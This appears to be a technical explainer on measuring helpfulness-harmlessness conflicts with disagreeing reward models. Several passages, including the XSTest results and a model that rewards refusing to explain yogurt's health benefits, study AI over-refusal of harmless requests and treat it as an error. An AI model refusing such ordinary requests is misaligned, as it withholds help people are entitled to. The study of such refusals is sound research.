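# Detecting value conflicts through disagreement among imperfect reward models

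## What is a value conflict, and how could reward models reveal one?

In the training of AI assistants, a value conflict is a case where doing better on one objective really means doing worse on another. An objective is something a response should achieve, such as helping the person who asked, causing no harm, or being true. A good answer can meet all of these objectives for most requests, but not for all. For example, better instructions for making a poison are more helpful to the person who asked for them, but also more dangerous.

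Developers have a practical reason to look for such cases. They usually train a language model toward several objectives, and where those objectives conflict, training resolves the conflict somehow, even if nobody has examined it. Finding these conflicts by reading responses is slow, so developers might instead use reward models, which they already have. A reward model is trained on human or AI judgements to score how good a response is. A developer can train one for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, run both on pairs of responses to the same prompt, and record a conflict flag whenever the two models rank a pair in opposite orders.

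Every reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for its objective, and makes mistakes. How reliable a flagged conflict is depends on where the scores come from.

### From preference pairs to margins

The raw material is the preference pair. Someone writes a prompt, a language model produces two responses, and an annotator marks the better one by some criterion. Training then turns many thousands of these choices into scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the statistics of paired comparisons. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, use it in its usual form:

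P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(y1) − r(y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(y) is the score the reward model gives to response y, and the difference r(y1) − r(y2) is the margin. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that an annotator picks y1, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 2 means 88%. Negative margins of the same size give the same chances for y2.

The reward model is typically a language model whose final layer has been changed to output a single number instead of predicting the next word. For each pair in the data, training computes the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice and adjusts the model to reduce the negative logarithm of that probability, called the loss. If the model scores the chosen response higher by 2, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the rejected response higher by 2, the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes have the largest effect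 on training.

This procedure does not fix the overall level of the scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that one can add any constant to all the scores for a prompt, and a different constant for the next prompt, without changing the fit to the data, because every margin stays the same. So if one response has a helpfulness score of 2 and a response to another prompt has a score of 1, we can't tell which is more helpful. Comparing a response's helpfulness score with its own harmlessness score is equally uninformative. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called single scores "not directly meaningful" and used differences when they tested their models for gender bias.

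Researchers can fix the level of the scores by adding to the training. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. Dai and colleagues also train their harmlessness model on labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, which makes zero the boundary between the two. Without such an addition, only margins within one prompt are meaningful. A conflict flag still works in that case because it uses only the signs of two margins, but scores that use the sizes of the margins need further assumptions.

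Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) lists an explanation of how Ponzi schemes work as a case where two reward models disagree, with a helpfulness score of 0.98 and a safety score of 0.21. Meta found that its scores matched human ratings well, which gives the numbers some support. But a margin compares two answers to the same question, so this single answer can't produce a conflict flag.

### Two responses, one prompt, a whole policy

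Suppose a user writes that she took paracetamol an hour ago, her headache is no better, and she wonders whether she can also take ibuprofen. The table gives four possible answers, with scores invented for illustration.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Yes, with the usual adult dose and no warnings | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| B. Declines to advise and suggests asking a pharmacist | −1.0 | 1.5 |
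| C. Yes, with the dose, the daily maximum, and the conditions (stomach ulcer, kidney disease, pregnancy) in which she should ask first | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| D. Take whatever stops the pain | −1.5 | −2.0 |

For a detailed answer A and a cautious answer B, the helpfulness model gives a margin of 3.0 in favour of A, which the formula converts into a 95% chance that an annotator judging helpfulness picks A. The harmlessness model gives a margin of 2.0 in favour of B, so an annotator judging harmlessness has only a 12% chance of picking A. The models rank the answers in opposite orders, so the developer flags the pair. If both models are right, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in the choice between A and B.

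But this prompt doesn't require a trade-off, because answer C has the top score in both columns. A prompt presents a conflict only if no available response is best on both objectives. Without C in the table, the same prompt would look conflicted, because A would be the most helpful answer and B the most harmless. Whether a prompt appears to present a conflict therefore depends partly on who, or what, wrote the candidate answers.

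A prompt-level conflict does imply that the two objectives disagree about at least one pair of responses. If no response is best on both objectives, the most helpful response and the most harmless one must be different, and (ties aside) the objectives rank them in opposite orders. So a search through all pairs, given correct scores, finds every prompt-level conflict among the candidates, but it also finds many pairs like A and B.

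*Llama 2* reports real scores of this kind. Its developers asked versions of their assistant, tuned with increasing shares of the safety data, for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. The version tuned with 10% of the data told a joke and scored 0.18 on safety and 0.66 on helpfulness. The 50% version declined and scored 0.94 on safety and 0.41 on helpfulness. The two measures rank these answers in opposite orders, so the pair is flagged. The 100% version also declined and scored slightly lower than the 50% version on both measures, so those two refusals are not flagged as a pair. None of the listed answers scores well on both measures, though perhaps a funnier and kinder joke would have.

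Developers ultimately release a policy, which is a language model treated as a rule for answering any prompt. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) uses the standard definition of a trade-off for policies. One policy dominates another if its average score is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, which for two objectives is a trade-off curve. Lee and colleagues trace this curve with a single model that takes the desired weights in its prompt, shifting the weight from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of a tenth. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model lists deer, ducks and bears if all the weight is on helpfulness. With equal weights, it adds that the user should check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

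If every prompt had a response that was best on both objectives, a policy that always gave that response would have the best average on both, and the front would shrink to a point. A long front therefore indicates either conflicts at some prompts or a policy that cannot learn to give the best response everywhere. Dai and colleagues have evidence that the training method also affects the apparent trade-off. They trained policies on helpfulness minus a fixed multiple of harm, trying seven multiples from 0.01 to 100. The extreme settings improved one objective at the other's expense. But even the moderate settings did worse than a method that adjusted the multiple during training, so some of the apparent trade-off had come from the fixed weights. A policy well inside the front can improve on both objectives at once. Over three rounds of their training, human ratings rose on both, and the share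 of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%.

### How developers came to train separate models

The practice began with two datasets that Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, collected separately. For one, crowdworkers asked a language model for help and picked the more helpful of two responses. For the other, in a task known as red-teaming, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Reward models trained on only one of these datasets scored well below 50%, the level of chance, on the other, because the preferences in one were close to the reverse of those in the other. To fix this, the team trained one model on a mix of both datasets, which worked better the larger the model was. The follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), also describes collecting the two kinds of data separately.

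*Llama 2* also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, on the grounds that a single model has trouble doing well on two objectives that sometimes trade off. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety test set the two were closer, with the helpfulness model at 62.8% and the safety model at 64.5%. Each model beat chance on the other's test set, probably because their training data overlapped. The helpfulness model was also trained on safety comparisons, and a tenth of the safety model's training data was helpfulness data.

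Dai and colleagues had annotators rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once, independently, for harmlessness. Given the question of how to become a serial killer, one response answers in an orderly way and is ranked higher for helpfulness, while the other refuses, mentions the legal risks and is ranked higher for harmlessness. Annotators also agreed with one another more often when they judged the criteria separately (69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%). *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) again trains two independent models on data labelled for both criteria, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on the same pair of models.

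Labelling the same response pairs for both helpfulness and harmlessness matters for detecting value conflicts. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats the older design as confounded because helpfulness labels exist only for one kind of prompt and harmlessness labels only for another, so the objective and the type of prompt vary together. A harmlessness model trained only on attacks has learned how to score refusals of attacks, so its score for an answer to an ordinary question about ibuprofen is an extrapolation.

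### What a conflict flag can mean

A flag on answers A and B has at least three possible explanations. The objectives may conflict, or one of the models may be wrong. People may also disagree, for example about how much risk an adult should be free to take with her own medicine, in which case there is no single right way to rank the two answers on harmlessness. Setting aside disagreement among people, there are four outcomes.

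| | Models rank the pair in opposite orders | Models rank the pair alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Objectives conflict** | True flag | Hidden conflict |
| **Objectives do not conflict** | False conflict | True agreement |

If exactly one of the two models orders a pair wrongly, the pair lands in the wrong cell of this table, so either a real conflict is missed or a false one appears. If both models order it wrongly, the errors cancel and the pair lands in the correct cell. A conflict flagged this way is real, but the response marked as more helpful is actually the less helpful one. A correct flag is therefore weaker evidence that the models are correct than it seems.

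Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, report results that allow a rough estimate of how common false conflicts are in one setting. They trained small reward models on only the helpfulness half or only the harmlessness half of Anthropic's data and tested them on benchmarks including XSTest, a set of prompts for catching needless refusals. Some XSTest prompts sound dangerous but are innocent, so the correct response is to answer them. On those, the helpfulness models picked the right response 91.4% of the time and the harmlessness models 5.8%. On the prompts that deserve a refusal, the figures were 11.5% and 98.7%.

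Tanwar and Atanasova do not count conflict flags, but their results imply a lower bound. The two kinds of model must have ranked at least 86% of pairs in opposite orders on the innocent prompts (91.4 minus 5.8), and at least 87% on the prompts that deserve refusal. These minimum flag rates are almost identical, even though refusing protects someone only in the second set. The models were small and their training was deliberately one-sided, and better models would presumably separate the two sets. Still, a high flag rate alone is very weak evidence of how much real conflict there is.

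The same caution applies to a result from Lee and colleagues. Their helpfulness and harmlessness models put only about 26% of response pairs in the same order on each of two datasets, whereas unrelated rankings would agree on half. They conclude that improving one objective usually worsens the other. But they also report that, on one of the datasets, their harmlessness model rewards a refusal to explain the health benefits of yogurt, while a harmlessness model they kept out of training penalises the same refusal. On the other dataset, the prompts are harmful and refusing is right. So at least on the dataset with the yogurt prompt, the disagreements include both real and false conflicts, in unknown proportions.

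Whether this conflict is real depends partly on what "harmless" means. If saying nothing is always the safest response, then a refusal beats a useful answer about yogurt on harmlessness by definition, and the conflict is real. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, ranks the response that offers more guidance higher when two responses are equally harmless. Under that rule, the yogurt conflict disappears. Anyone counting conflicts has to settle such definitions first.

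### Error or finding

An older, less hopeful view treats disagreement between sources of reward as a sign of error. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) imagine Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A method that learns from her words confidently infers that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her behaviour infers just as confidently that she prefers cake. Both methods are meant to infer Alice's true reward, so at least one is confidently wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the system to fall back on a broader range of possible rewards until it learns more. Similarly, Eisenstein and colleagues hold that when several reward models for the same objective disagree about a response, the combined score should go down.

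That is within-objective disagreement. A conflict flag records between-objective disagreement, which can occur even when both models are perfect, as a perfect helpfulness model and a perfect harmlessness model would still disagree about the serial-killer question. That disagreement may be what the developer is looking for, and averaging the two scores would discard it.

The scores alone do not determine which reading is right. In a second example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice asks for the shortest flight although she has usually bought cheap ones. They treat her request and her history as two imperfect reports of a single preference, and suggest that the assistant ask her before booking. One could equally treat speed and price as two objectives and call the clash between them a value conflict. The scores would be the same under both readings, which differ in what each source is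 supposed to measure, a choice made before anyone computes a margin.

For helpfulness and harmlessness models, that decision favours interpreting a disagreement as a real conflict, but it does not rule out error. Each model still measures its own objective imperfectly, so the same pair of scores can reflect both an error and a real conflict.

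## How is disagreement turned into a conflict score?

A conflict flag is a yes-or-no record for one pair of responses. To get a number for a whole dataset or model, researchers have to decide what to count. They have tried pairs of responses, whole rankings, single responses, and directions inside a reward model. These measures would differ even if every reward score were correct, because they define conflict differently.

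The four answers to the question about paracetamol and ibuprofen are a useful test case. Answer A, which gives a dose with no warnings, scored 2.0 on helpfulness and −0.5 on harmlessness. Answer B, which says to ask a pharmacist, scored −1.0 and 1.5. Answer C, which gives a dose with its conditions, scored 2.4 and 1.8. Answer D, which says to take whatever works, scored −1.5 and −2.0.

### Reward consistency

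Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, start from ordinary preference data, in which each prompt x comes with a chosen response yw and a rejected response yl. They call such a pair reward-consistent if the chosen response scores higher on every one of k objectives:

r_j(x, yw) > r_j(x, yl) for every j from 1 to k

One of their examples is the question of whether siblings should be allowed to marry. The first response says no and gives genetic and legal reasons, for a helpfulness score of 0.6 and a harmlessness score of 0.9. The second mentions that some cultures practised it and advises against it (0.5 and 0.8). The third says little more than no (0.4 and 1.0). Choosing the first over the second is consistent with both scores, but choosing the second over the third is not, because the third has the higher harmlessness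 score.

None of these answers is harmful, but a harmlessness gap of 0.2 is enough to make the pair inconsistent because only the signs of the margins count, not their size.

The definition also depends on which response is labeled "chosen". If both reward models score the rejected response higher, the pair counts as inconsistent even though both models rank the responses the same way. Inconsistency therefore does not always indicate a conflict, and the 60% of pairs that are inconsistent in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, may include some of this kind.

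Ties also cause trouble, because a tie on any objective fails the strict inequality. In *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) use a close variant for image generators that handles ties better. For each pair, they record a win, tie or loss on every dimension, such as beauty or fit to the prompt, and count a conflict only when the overall winner loses on some dimension.

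#### The link to training

Xu, Tong and colleagues connect their definition to training through a lemma. Its setting is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without building a separate reward model first. Two multi-objective versions of DPO, called MODPO and SPO, train on pairs labelled for objective 1 and bring in objective 2 through a reward model's margin. Each pair then contributes a gradient, meaning a direction and size for the change to the model's parameters. The direction is always the one that makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The size is proportional to

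weight = sigmoid( m + (w2/w1) × [r2(yw) − r2(yl)] )

where w1 and w2 are the importance of the two objectives, and m is the margin by which the model in training currently favours the rejected response. Let G1 be the gradient for objective 1 alone and ΔG2 the change that objective 2 makes to it. According to the lemma, G1 · ΔG2 ≥ 0 if and only if the pair is reward-consistent. A negative product means that the two objectives pull against each other.

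The medicine example shows how strong that pull is. At the start of training m is 0, so the weight is 0.50 without objective 2, which here is harmlessness. Suppose a developer trains for helpfulness on the choice of A over B and gives harmlessness equal importance. The harmlessness margin is −2.0, so the weight drops to 0.12. For the choice of C over A, the harmlessness margin is +2.3, so the weight rises to 0.91. The direction of the step stays the same in both cases. The term "opposed gradients" therefore overstates the effect, because harmlessness slows the step toward A but never turns it into a step toward B.

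Because the second reward changes only the weight, the lemma comes close to restating the definition. It also assumes that the label is right about objective 1 and the reward model is right about objective 2. The lemma covers one pair at a time, but in real training different pairs change the same parameters and can interfere with one another.

The argument also works cleanly only for two objectives. Xu, Tong and colleagues extend it to three and conclude that the gradient grows only for consistent pairs, but their formula doesn't support this. With three objectives, the gradient's weight depends on the weighted sum of the two extra margins. If these margins are +2 and −1 and count equally, the sum is positive and the gradient's weight rises, even though the pair is inconsistent.

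#### What more sampling changes

Inconsistent pairs in a dataset may result from which responses were collected rather than from the prompts. Xu, Tong and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback, another public dataset, had a language model write n new responses to each, and added the two original ones. They scored all the responses and looked for a pair in which one beat the other on every objective. As n rose from 2 to 16, the share of prompts with no such pair fell, whether they used two, three or four objectives. They added the fourth objective, conciseness, as a hard case.

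This is useful for someone who needs training pairs, but much less useful for judging whether the objectives conflict. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why. With two objectives and no ties, the search fails only if one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. At n = 2 there are four responses, and two unrelated rankings would be exact reverses once in 24 prompts. At n = 8 there are ten responses, and the chance is about one in 3.6 million. The failure rate would therefore fall quickly even for unrelated objectives.

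A successful search can also leave a conflict unresolved. Without answer C, answers A and B to the medicine prompt conflict, but each beats D on both objectives, so A over D and B over D are two consistent pairs to train on.

Pair-level and prompt-level results can move in opposite directions as more responses are sampled. If the two rankings are unrelated, the chance that the same response ranks first in both is one in four with four responses and one in eighteen with eighteen. Prompt-level conflict therefore becomes more common, while failures to find a consistent pair become very rare. But a larger sample may also contain an answer like C, which removes the conflict. The failure rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, so an audit needs to record separately whether any response ranked first on everything.

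### Agreement between two rankings

Instead of judging pairs one by one, one can ask how similarly two reward models rank many responses. Rank agreement is the share of response pairs that both models put in the same order. Without ties, it is simply 100% minus the share of pairs with a conflict flag. Spearman's correlation uses the ranks themselves. If d is the difference between a response's two ranks and n is the number of responses, then

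ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The rank correlation runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, with values around 0 for unrelated rankings. In the medicine example, helpfulness ranks the answers C, A, B, D and harmlessness ranks them C, B, A, D. The two rankings order five of the six pairs the same way, so agreement is 83%. Their correlation is 0.8.

Lee and colleagues, whose helpfulness and harmlessness models agreed on only 26% of pairs, also measured other objectives. They scored responses from a model they had not yet trained for any of them. HH-RLHF (the Anthropic data) and BeaverTails contain dialogue, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts.

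| Data | Objectives | Agreement | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails | Humour and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| HH-RLHF | Humour and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| TL;DR | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| TL;DR | Summary quality (second model) and faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 |

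The last two columns give almost the same information. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, 43.6% agreement implies a Spearman correlation of about −0.19, which matches the table.

Lee and colleagues interpret the summary rows as a case where the objectives barely conflict, and their training results fit this interpretation. With the second summary-quality model, their method gave nearly identical responses whatever the weights, and even training a separate policy for each weighting produced only a slight spread.

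Agreement near 50% can also come from noise in the reward models. If one of the two models ordered pairs at random, it would agree with the other on about half of them, however strongly the real objectives conflicted. Much less noise can still bring agreement close to 50%. Suppose that two objectives are opposed on every pair, and that each reward model orders 68% of pairs correctly, with independent errors. The models disagree when both are right (46% of pairs) or both are wrong (10%), and they agree on the remaining 44%, where exactly one is wrong. Completely opposed objectives would then produce almost the same agreement figure as the summary rows. An accuracy of 68% is not unusually low, as Meta's two reward models for *Llama 2* agreed with annotators on about 63% to 65% of pairs in their own test sets.

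This invented case shows that the agreement rate alone cannot rule out a conflict between summary quality and faithfulness, though it doesn't show that the two are opposed. It also shows that the same 44% means something different for accurate and inaccurate models. An average can also obscure differences between types of request. If two models agree on every pair from cooking questions and disagree on every pair from requests for weapons, their agreement rate on an equal mix is 50%. That rate makes their judgments look unrelated, although they don't look unrelated on either type of request alone.

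Agreement well below 50% is harder to explain by chance, because independent random errors pull agreement toward 50%, not below it. The 26% agreement between helpfulness and harmlessness therefore needs a systematic cause. This may be a real conflict or a bias in one of the models, such as the reward for refusing to discuss yogurt. Length may partly explain the low agreement between humour and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues describe the humour model as a classifier that rewards brief, casual replies, but they define helpful replies as thorough and detailed. The two models would therefore rank a short joke and a long explanation in opposite orders, even if the explanation were funny.

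Lee and colleagues don't say whether the two responses in each of the table's pairs answer the same prompt. If they pooled responses across prompts, some of the disagreement may come from differences between the prompts, because standard training lets the level of the scores shift from one prompt to the next. A developer also never has to choose between responses to different prompts. For detecting value conflicts, it's safer to compute agreement within each prompt and then average.

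### Opposite signs within a group

Reinforcement learning for language models now often works with groups. The model writes G responses to a prompt, and each response's reward counts only relative to the others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, apply this to several rewards at once. For response n and objective i, they compute a group-relative advantage:

A_n^i = (score of response n on objective i − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)

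Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a response's advantage is positive on one objective and negative on another, the two partly cancel when the method adds them. Liu and colleagues flag such a response as conflicting and leave it out of the update, but they never flag a response because of an advantage of zero. They test the rule on tool use and on two reward models for usefulness and harmlessness, and track the share of flagged responses as a "conflict ratio".

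In the medicine example, the mean helpfulness score is 0.475 and the mean harmlessness score is 0.2. Answer A is above the mean for helpfulness and below it for harmlessness, B is the reverse, C is above both means, and D is below both. The rule therefore flags A and B.

Liu and colleagues consider this strict for mild disagreements and offer a softer version, which measures how much of the signal survives the addition:

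ratio = |sum of w_i × A_n^i| / (sum of |w_i × A_n^i| + a small constant)

The ratio is 1 if all advantages have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely. With equal weights, A has a ratio of 0.32 and B a ratio close to 0. Liu and colleagues report using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, either of which would still drop both. But a response with advantages of 1.0 and −0.1, which the strict rule would remove, has a ratio of 0.82 and would be kept.

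Both versions judge a single response, not a pair, and this leads to an objection from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*. The sign of an advantage is the sign of the response's summed margins over the other members of its group:

sign(A_n^i) = sign( sum over j of (r_n^i − r_j^i) )

Whether a response gets a flag therefore depends on the other responses it is grouped with. Suppose the language model had written a second careless answer, E, instead of answer C. Answer E advises a double dose of both drugs and scores −1.2 on helpfulness and −2.2 on harmlessness.

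| | Group A, B, C, D | Group A, B, D, E |
|---|---|---|
| Mean helpfulness | 0.475 | −0.425 |
| Mean harmlessness | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| A relative to the means | Above on helpfulness, below on harmlessness | Above on both |
| Flag on A? | Yes | No |
| Flag on B? | Yes | Yes |

Answer A and its scores have not changed, but the flag disappears because, among worse answers, A's missing warnings no longer put it below average. The margins between A and B are also unchanged, so a pairwise conflict flag would record the same conflict in both groups.

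Xu, Chen and colleagues measured how often flags change when the group changes. They took 128 prompts and four responses to each from a small language model, then enlarged each group from 4 responses to 64 while keeping the original four and their rewards fixed. With two rewards, 16.2% of the flags changed, in one direction or the other. With three rewards, 27.1% did. They also compared groups of the same size with different members. With two rewards, the flags differed in 9.2% of comparisons for groups of 4 and 5.4% for groups of 64. With three rewards, they differed in 15.9% and 6.1%.

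Fixed rules computed their rewards for correct tool calls, length and format, so the changes came from the composition of the group and not from reward model error. The exact rates may not carry over to helpfulness and harmlessness models, whose scores are more fine-grained, but the formula applies to any scores. Larger groups help because their means vary less. Even in a very large group, a response is scored relative to what the current language model typically writes, so the flag still depends on that model.

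Xu, Chen and colleagues also looked for cases where one response Pareto-dominates another, meaning it is no worse on any reward and better on at least one. With two rewards, 88.4% of the flagged responses dominated or were dominated by at least one other response in their group of four. With three rewards, the figure was 86.7%. So most responses that the rule discards as conflicting can still be compared with at least one other response without conflict.

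Most of those comparisons depend on ties. In the two-reward run, 52,421 dominance relations involved a flagged response, but only 6,374 of them, about 12%, were strict improvements on both rewards. In the rest, one reward was exactly equal. Rule-based rewards often tie, but reward models that output long decimals almost never do. The share of flagged responses with a conflict-free comparison could therefore be quite different for helpfulness and harmlessness models, and would need to be measured.

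### Angles between directions inside a reward model

The measures so far use only scores. Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, uses a model's internal activations instead. A typical reward model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the activation vector h, and its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum, r = w · h + b. An objective can be represented as a direction in the space of these vectors. If the model has several outputs, the direction can be the weights of the objective's own output. It can also be extracted by contrasting the activations of better and worse responses.

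The library compares two such directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It labels them aligned if the cosine is above 0.5, orthogonal if it is between −0.2 and 0.2, and in conflict if it is below −0.3. It gives no label to values from 0.2 to 0.5 or from −0.3 to −0.2.

Nadaf applied this to two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, using directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. No pair of directions was classed as conflicting. The cosines ranged from 0.534 to 0.917 in Skywork and from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM. Nadaf describes ArmoRM's directions as aligned but weaker, although 0.341 falls in the range that has no label.

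This result doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' 26% agreement, though the two look very different. Skywork gives one overall score, which already includes any trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Its directions for the two may also share a "better overall" component, which would raise the cosine. The measure also can't directly compare separately trained reward models, such as the helpfulness and harmlessness models that most developers train, because their activation spaces have no common coordinates. Comparing them would first require a shared space.

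Objectives that the thresholds label "aligned" can also produce many conflict flags. Suppose the objectives are two outputs of one model, and the differences between responses are spread evenly across all directions of its activation space. Then the share of response pairs they rank in opposite orders equals the angle between the objectives divided by 180 degrees (a standard result in geometry, which Nadaf doesn't use). A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, so two objectives at the edge of "aligned" would produce a flag on a third of all pairs. At the conflict threshold of −0.3, the share would be about 60%.

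Real responses don't differ evenly in all directions, which can make the cosine misleading. In a toy model with two activations, suppose helpfulness has the direction (1, 0) and harmlessness has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.6, which counts as aligned. If the difference between complying and refusing is (1, −2) for requests about weapons, helpfulness favours complying by 1 and harmlessness favours refusing by 1. The library would label this model conflict-free, even though the two values conflict on every such pair.

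Nadaf also warns against treating linear readings of this kind as causes. For one preference pair in each of three categories, he ranked the 64 components of each model by their linear contribution to the score. He then swapped each component's activations between the better and the worse response and recorded how much the score changed. The rank correlation between linear contribution and measured change averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. The test was small and examined components rather than the directions used for conflict, but it gives no reason to assume that an angle shows what changes the score.

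### Where the measures part ways

The measures give different results on the medicine example, and a second set of invented scores shows their differences more clearly. Three responses, X, Y and Z, have helpfulness scores of 0, 2 and 2.5, and harmlessness scores of 0, 0.5 and 4. Both reward models rank them Z, Y, X from highest to lowest.

| Measure | What it judges | Answers A, B, C, D | Responses X, Y, Z |
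|---|---|---|---|
| Reward consistency, trying either response as the chosen one | A pair | 1 of 6 pairs inconsistent (A and B) | 0 of 3 pairs |
| Rank agreement and Spearman | A set of responses | 83% and 0.8 | 100% and 1.0 |
| Opposite advantage signs | A response in its group | Flags A and B | Flags Y |
| Cosine of directions | A reward model | Not determined by the scores | Not determined by the scores |
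| No response best on both | A prompt | No conflict (C is best) | No conflict (Z is best) |

In the second set, the two models rank the responses in the same order, yet the group rule flags Y. The mean is 1.5 on both objectives, and Y is above it on helpfulness but below it on harmlessness, because Z's high score raises the harmlessness mean. The softer ratio is about 0.1, so that version would drop Y too. This may be reasonable for a training method, since the two signals for Y cancel. But it's worthless as evidence of a value conflict, because choosing Z over Y improves both helpfulness and harmlessness.

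The scores don't determine the cosine between the two directions for either set. Different activations can produce the same scores with the directions at almost any angle, so the label could be "aligned" or "in conflict".

The pairwise flag is the most useful of these measures for finding cases that a person should examine, because it depends only on the two responses and their scores. It still needs the prompt-level check to catch pairs like A and B, where a third answer removes the conflict.

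## How many conflict flags would random error alone produce?

Even when two reward models are fairly good, many of the conflicts they flag can be mistakes. The expected number of mistakes depends on how accurate the models are and how common real conflicts are, and it is calculated the same way as false positives in medical screening.

### The flag as a screening test

Let a be the helpfulness model's pairwise accuracy, meaning the share of pairs it orders correctly, and let b be the harmlessness model's. Suppose that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one gives no hint about whether the other is also mistaken. (Models with similar training data may well break this assumption.) Exactly one of the two models is then wrong with probability

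f = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

A single error hides a real conflict, or creates a false one where the objectives agree. If the objectives really conflict on a share c of the pairs, the share of pairs with a flag is

d = c(1 − f) + (1 − c)f

If two models are each right 75% of the time, f is 0.375. If 10% of 10,000 pairs are real conflicts, the pairs divide as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
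|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives conflict | 625 | 375 | 1,000 |
| Objectives do not conflict | 3,375 | 5,625 | 9,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

The flag rate is 40%, four times the real conflict rate, and would be 37.5% even if there were no conflicts. Only 15.6% of flagged pairs are real conflicts, so someone reading them at random would go through about six to find one. The flags still carry some information, since an unflagged pair has only a 6.3% chance of being a conflict. But about 62 of the 625 correct flags are correct only because both models are wrong.

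### Working back to the real rate

A developer who knows the flag rate and both accuracies can solve the second formula for c:

c = (d − f) / (1 − 2f)

In the example, this gives 0.025 / 0.25, or 10%, which is the correct rate. Rogan and Gladen published the general version in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, using error rates estimated from human-labelled examples.

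The denominator is a standard measure of test quality called Youden's J. For conflict flags it equals (2a − 1)(2b − 1), and it reaches zero when f is 0.5, leaving the formula undefined. Two models that are each 75% accurate, halfway between guessing and perfection, have a J of only 0.25. The variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J² (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). With two 75% models and 10,000 pairs, chance variation in the flag rate alone makes the estimate of c uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way. With two 60% models, the uncertainty is about 25 points, because their flag rate would only rise from 48% to 52% as the real conflict rate went from zero to 100%.

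Small errors in the assumed accuracy can also change the estimate substantially. If the flag rate is 40%, a developer who believes that both models are 77% accurate will estimate that 16% of pairs conflict, while one who believes they are 72% accurate will get −2%. Both beliefs are plausible for models whose true accuracy is 75%, because testing each model on 1,000 labelled pairs measures its accuracy only to within about 3 points. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate becomes negative whenever the observed rate is below the false positive rate, and calls such a value meaningless. The developer can at least tell from a negative estimate that chance or a wrong assumption has affected the result.

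Accuracies measured on one set of responses may not hold for another. Fiedler had a language model, Mistral Large, judge whether two other models had answered biology questions correctly. The judge's J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In simulations, correcting both models' results with the judge's error rates on one model's answers could make the comparison less accurate than no correction. On the real data, this correction once gave a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Fiedler studied grades for single answers, not conflict flags, but the formula is the same. A developer should therefore measure a and b on pairs like the ones in the audit, written by the same language models.

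### What accuracy is realistic?

Many current reward models are no more accurate than the 75% in the example. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists pairwise accuracies for about twenty models on RMB, the benchmark that covers helpfulness and harmlessness. Most fall between 60% and 75%, and the best reaches 81.2%. The paper's own model, which produces a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number, correctly orders 80.8% of helpfulness pairs and 74.0% of harmlessness pairs.

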